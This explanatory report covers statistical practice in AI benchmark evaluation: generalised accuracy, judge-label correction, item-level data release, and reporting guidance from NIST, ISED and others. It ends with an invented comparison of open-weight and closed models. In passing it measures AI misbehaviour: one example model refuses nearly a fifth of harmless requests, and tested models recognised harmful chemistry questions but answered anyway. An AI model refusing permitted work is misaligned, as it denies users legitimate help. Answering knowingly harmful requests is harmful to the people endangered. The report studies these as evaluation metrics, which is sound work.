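In NIST AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology applied mixed-effects models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular items in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar items. People usually call both "accuracy".

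Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can be nearly the same while their uncertainty is very different. If a model always gives the same answers and gets 80 of 100 items right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and running the test again would add no information. Its generalised accuracy is estimated at 80%, give or take about 8 points, because another hundred items might have been easier or harder. Benchmark accuracy is enough to tell whether a new version does better on the same test, but readers who want to predict performance on their own questions need generalised accuracy.

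The second estimate is reliable only if the items resemble a random sample from a population that matters. If a benchmark's designers picked the items that earlier models got wrong, no regression can recover how often a model would succeed on ordinary questions. The regression also needs a term for any source that items share, such as the rules behind DiagnosticIQ's questions. Otherwise it will treat related items as independent and understate the uncertainty.

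### Adding automated grades

Sometimes items are plentiful and reliable grades are scarce. A judge model can label thousands of responses, but people may have time for only a few dozen in each subgroup. Prediction-powered methods use the human grades to correct the judge:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate − judge's rate on the responses people graded)

Imagine that a judge labels 12% of 1,000 responses in one subgroup unsafe. People grade 50 of them at random and find eight unsafe (16%), including all five that the judge had labelled unsafe (10%). The corrected rate is

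12% + (16% − 10%) = 18%

The estimate that combines the judge's labels with the 50 human grades has a standard error of about 3.5 points, compared with 5.2 for the human grades alone. The improvement depends on how closely the judge agrees with people. A judge whose labels were unrelated to the human ones would make the estimate worse.

Smoothing then applies partial pooling to the corrected rates, so that the estimate for a subgroup with few human grades also uses data from the other subgroups. This assumes that people graded a random sample within every subgroup and that the subgroups are reasonably alike. For example, a judge that works well in English may miss most harmful responses in Amharic. With only ten human grades in Amharic, pooling would pull the Amharic estimate towards those for languages in which the judge makes few mistakes, and the evaluator might never notice the error.

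### Choosing the level of detail

The decision at hand should determine which splits to consider. A company choosing a model for a medical helpline needs separate results for self-harm and professional advice, but probably not for copyright. Someone picking one model for general office work may need only the overall score and a warning about any very weak area. Choosing the splits before seeing the results also limits the number of comparisons.

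The next step is to compare the variation one expects between subgroups with the sampling error. A subgroup's own score predicts its true accuracy better than the overall average does if its sampling variance is smaller than the real variance between subgroups, which means

items per subgroup > p(1 − p) ÷ (standard deviation between subgroups)²

At an accuracy of around 80%, this requires:

| Standard deviation between subgroups | Minimum items per subgroup |
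|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 |
| 5 points | 64 |
| 2 points | 400 |

With fewer items, the evaluator can merge similar subgroups, pool them partially or collect more data. The evaluator can estimate the expected variation from an earlier study or a pilot. Contreras's domains narrowly pass this test because the real variation has a standard deviation of about 10 points and the sampling error is about 8.

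Comparing two models within a subgroup takes many more items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, an evaluator needs about 250 independent items, or about 430 if correcting for ten such comparisons. Detecting a 20-point gap takes a quarter as many. Testing both models on the same items usually lowers these numbers, but they rise if the items are related to each other.

Rare but severe hazards are an exception, because an evaluator may need to report them separately even when there are few items. In that case, the upper limit on the violation rate matters more than the score. A model that gives no unsafe response to 30 independent prompts about nerve agents, for example, could still have a true violation rate of almost 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 prompts with no unsafe responses.

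## What do evaluators publish, and what should a comparison report?

Readers can reweight an average, or check whether two models really differ, only if the evaluator publishes the underlying results. Researchers have asked for these results for years, and government bodies have begun to ask for them too, but most public scores still come with very little supporting information.

### The case for publishing more than averages

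Some early arguments for breaking down results concerned fairness between groups of people. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out that reporting a system's performance separately for different groups is simple in principle, but the results depend on many design choices, which they ask evaluators to document.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader case against relying on averages. One of its examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but was wrong about 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The same system would have scored much higher if tested only on light-skinned faces. In another example, an AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers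 that all six had found.

Burnell and colleagues want benchmark designers to label items with features that are likely to affect performance. They want evaluators to break results down by those features, explain how they calculated any average, and publish every result for every item. They cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. The figure is old, but in 2023 they could name few good examples, one of which was HELM, the benchmark project that later produced HELM Safety.

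### What results for each item can show

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish item-level results by default. To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Each entry is designed to record the item, the input the model actually received, the model's settings, its response and its score.

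One use of such data is to find faulty items. Suppose that five of ten models answer each of two questions correctly. The five strongest models get the first question right, and the five weakest get the second one right. Both questions contribute equally to the average, but the second may well have a wrong answer key or misleading wording. Test designers look for such questions by calculating

discrimination = correlation, across models, between the score on one item and the total score on all other items

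The researchers measured discrimination for 567 items from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, using 66 models from before November 2023. One item had a discrimination of 0.84, meaning that strong models usually got it right and weak ones usually didn't. Other items had values close to zero or negative. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor that experts had reviewed, had a smaller share of poor items, though still some. The researchers tested the two benchmarks on different models, which could account for part of the improvement.

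Item-level results can also show that a benchmark measures something other than its stated subject. Task 15 of bAbI tests simple deduction with questions such as what Emily the wolf is afraid of, given that wolves are afraid of mice. When researchers grouped about 1,000 of these items by which models tended to get them right, they found three clusters that matched the correct answers almost perfectly. Every item with the answer "sheep" was in one cluster, nearly all the "wolf" items were in another, and the "mouse" and "cat" items made up most of the third. The scores therefore partly reflect which animals a model tends to name. Going by the published counts, a model that always answered "wolf" would get about a third of the items right.

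In the same kind of analysis on MMLU-Pro, differences between models followed types of thinking, such as multi-step calculation or recall of facts, more closely than subjects such as physics or psychology. This suggests that the usual breakdown by subject may not be the most informative. The researchers treat the types of thinking as descriptive categories because GPT-5 proposed the labels and people then revised them.

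### What is missing from public results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information accompanies published scores. It combines about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

| What they checked | Finding |
|---|---|
| Results without at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Documentation available for the median benchmark | 10.7% of the fields |
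| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Sets of comparable results from several organisations that differ by more than 5% | 51.9% (94 of 181) |

The missing settings are usually the temperature and the maximum response length. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

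These figures describe what Reuel and colleagues' system could collect, which may be less than the evaluators published. A score of 10.7% corresponds to 3 of the 28 fields, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation record. The median benchmark therefore had no record, although its designers may have described it well in a paper.

The 5% threshold behind the 51.9% figure ignores sampling error, so some of the disagreements on small benchmarks could be due to chance. Of all the model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party, only 7.2% differed by more than 5%, perhaps because many of the pairs had no scores on a shared metric.

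Reuel and colleagues' remedy for vague averages is to record exactly where each score comes from. "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH", for example, becomes a path with five levels:

MATH family → Artificial Analysis → MATH-500 → advanced mathematics → accuracy

"Family" here means a group of related benchmarks, not models. Scores for a risk category, a language or a school subject have their own paths, so a reader can trace an overall claim to the results that support it. Evaluators don't have to fill in every field, and the system shows what is missing without grading anyone.

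The path separates the parts of a benchmark but doesn't specify how to average over models. Reuel and colleagues do collect each model's release date, number of parameters and whether its weights are available, which would help readers compare open-weight and closed models more fairly.

### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST's CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described the practices as preliminary and voluntary and invited comments until the end of March. The draft encourages evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). It also distinguishes variation between runs from variation between samples of items.

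The guide still seems to have been a draft in July 2026, when *Best Practice*, a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, linked to that version. CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November it requested comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that draft.

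The International Network is a group of nine countries and the European Union. In its document for outside evaluators, it accepts averages for headline comparisons but calls them "insufficient on their own". It recommends the mean for typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk, with standard errors or intervals for both. It also asks evaluators to record the model's version, settings and provider, and whether its safeguards were on.

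The Network asks evaluators to retain full logs of inputs and outputs, but not to publish them. Its document also excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results, so it offers no guidance on violation rates, over-refusal or what a gap between open-weight and closed models means.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), covers a wider range of tests. ISED asks evaluators to report the purpose of the test, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. It also asks for confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers may not really be better.

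That conclusion is right for 100 questions, but overlapping intervals don't always mean that two models are indistinguishable. Suppose that on the same 1,000 questions, one model scores 83% and another 86%. Their intervals, about 81–85% and 84–88%, overlap. Whether the difference is significant depends on how many questions only one of the two models got right:

| | Only the first model right | Only the second model right | Difference | Standard error |
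|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models | 10 | 40 | 3 points | 0.7 points |
| Unrelated models | 115 | 145 | 3 points | 1.6 points |

The difference is more than four standard errors from zero in the first case and less than two in the second. Readers can tell which case applies from item-level results, but not from the two scores and their intervals alone.

### What critics of the NIST draft want added

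The Princeton comment comes from the group behind the agent reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues. The group argues that reporting only accuracy leaves out much of what users need to know, and asks for separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It also wants reports to show how much the results on each task vary between runs, how performance changes when prompts are reworded, and how severe the worst failures are.

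The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton University researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Their study ran each task five times, which costs roughly five times as much as running it once. The International Network does not say what evaluators with small budgets should prioritize.

The Princeton researchers also support publishing transcripts of what agents do. In transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of violation. They could not have learned this from the agents' final accuracy scores.

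In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil-rights and civil-society groups asked for results by protected class, such as race, religion, sex and disability, when AI is used in areas such as housing, lending, employment or healthcare. They also asked evaluators to check whether a model gives different answers when only a person's protected class changes. The Alliance had tested whether language models steer homebuyers towards particular areas because of their race.

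A table with one row per model wouldn't meet this request, and most benchmarks couldn't supply the extra detail. NFHA says existing benchmarks weren't designed to detect this kind of discrimination, so it asks NIST to support new ones.

### Objections to publishing everything

If evaluators publish test items, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate later scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that publication also helps developers filter known items out of their training data and helps outsiders investigate suspicious scores. Filtering depends on developers choosing to do it. ISED is more cautious because developers can also use published items to generate similar ones for training. It proposes withholding part of each test set, but says this would reduce the risk substantially only if the withheld part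 were large.

Other options are to delay publication for a fixed period or to limit access to approved researchers. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on hidden datasets. Developers who submit a model learn how it compares with others on the same metrics without seeing the data.

An evaluator with a secret test can still publish a score for each model, or a table that marks each numbered item right or wrong without showing its text. This table would be enough to find MMLU's suspicious items and to make the comparison between the 83% and 86% models. It wouldn't show what is wrong with an item, and nobody could have explained the bAbI clusters without seeing the answers.

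Some benchmark items are dangerous to publish. A benchmark on chemical weapons may contain correct instructions for making them, and a record of successful jailbreaks can be used to attack the tested models. ISED suggests three levels of disclosure. The public would get a general description of the data and how the evaluators checked it, trusted bodies such as government institutes could see more, and developers could receive the details they need to fix a weakness. Even a table of violation rates by hazard could help someone choose the model most likely to comply with harmful requests, so evaluators have to weigh that risk against the value of warning users.

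Evaluators can publish useful results while keeping their test data private. Scale AI did this with DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 models and found that they were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. It also found that models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

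Publishing results takes less work than producing them, because the evaluator already has the responses and mostly needs to check, convert and upload files. Labelling every item by topic or difficulty takes more effort, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, but other researchers can add labels later if the results and the items are available. Burnell and colleagues also mention researchers' fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish a discovery first. They suggest that funders could require publication, and that datasets could have identifiers so that whoever produced the results gets credit when others use them.

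Detailed results make selective reading easier. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance where possible and correcting for multiple comparisons. The International Network describes preregistration, in which researchers fix their plan before collecting data, as best practice. An evaluator could publish the planned breakdowns in full and label any others as exploratory. If the data stayed private, the evaluator could still report selectively, and nobody else could check.

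### A table for comparing open-weight and closed models

The guidance covers some of what such a comparison needs. The rest follows from the ways in which the studies discussed earlier could mislead.

| Information | Who asks for it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The International Network, ISED |
| Host and compression | The International Network |
| Whether safeguards were on | The International Network |
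| Intervals for scores | The International Network, ISED |
| Robustness and consistency | Princeton University researchers |
| Violation and over-refusal rates together | Inference: a low violation rate can come from refusing too much |
| Family, size and release date | Inference: these can create a gap that openness didn't cause |
| Group averages with their weighting | Inference from Burnell and colleagues, who ask evaluators to explain how they aggregate |

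In the following invented example, an evaluator tests three closed and four open-weight models. The closed models run with their providers' filters, so the evaluator adds a standard filter to the open-weight ones.

| Model | Type | Family and tier | Version | Parameters | Released | Host | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Closed | A, flagship | 2026-03-10 | Undisclosed | March 2026 | Developer | Provider's filter |
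| A2 | Closed | A, compact | 2026-03-10 | Undisclosed | March 2026 | Developer | Provider's filter |
| B1 | Closed | B, flagship | 2026-05-02 | Undisclosed | May 2026 | Developer | Provider's filter |
| C1 | Open-weight | C, flagship | 3.0, uncompressed | 400 billion | April 2026 | Evaluator | Added filter |
| C2 | Open-weight | C, compact | 3.0, uncompressed | 30 billion | April 2026 | Evaluator | Added filter |
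| C3 | Open-weight | C, compact | 2.0, 4-bit | 8 billion | September 2025 | Evaluator | Added filter |
| D1 | Open-weight | D, flagship | 1.0, uncompressed | 120 billion | June 2026 | Outside company | Added filter |

The evaluator asks each model 1,000 questions twice in the same words and once in different words, then sends it 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests. The evaluator measures robustness as the fall in accuracy after rewording, and consistency as the share of questions that get the same answer both times they are asked in the same words. The margins are 95% intervals, calculated by treating the items as independent.

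| Model | Accuracy (%) | Fall after rewording (points) | Consistency (%) | Violation rate (%) | Over-refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 88 ± 2 | 2 ± 2 | 94 ± 1 | 6 ± 2 | 18 ± 4 |
| A2 | 79 ± 3 | 4 ± 2 | 88 ± 2 | 14 ± 3 | 9 ± 3 |
| B1 | 85 ± 2 | 3 ± 2 | 81 ± 2 | 22 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 |
| C1 | 86 ± 2 | 3 ± 2 | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 3 | 8 ± 3 |
| C2 | 78 ± 3 | 5 ± 2 | 87 ± 2 | 24 ± 4 | 6 ± 2 |
| C3 | 64 ± 3 | 9 ± 3 | 80 ± 2 | 48 ± 5 | 11 ± 3 |
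| D1 | 83 ± 2 | 4 ± 2 | 92 ± 2 | 16 ± 4 | 5 ± 2 |

A1 has the lowest violation rate but refuses almost a fifth of harmless requests. C1 is nearly as accurate, with twice the violation rate but less than half the over-refusal rate. Which model is better depends on how it will be used, and a single safety score would not show this tradeoff.

The group summaries come after the individual results. For violation rates they would be:

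| Summary | Closed | Open-weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model counts equally | 14% | 25% | 11 points |
| Each family counts equally | 16% | 22% | 6 points |
| Flagships only | 14% | 14% | none |
| Lowest and highest model | 6%, 22% | 12%, 48% | |

All of these summaries are correct. The 11-point gap comes largely from C3, a small, compressed model from the previous year. Without it, the open-weight average falls to 17% and the gap shrinks to about 3 points. If an evaluator published only the first row, readers could not discover this.

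A comparison should also report an interval for the gap, whose width depends on what the evaluator is claiming. For these seven models, tested on similar requests, the gap is 11 points with a margin of roughly 3. If the claim is about closed and open-weight models in general, the standard error is about 9 points, because the models within each group differ so much. That standard error is probably too small, since three of the four open-weight models belong to the same family.
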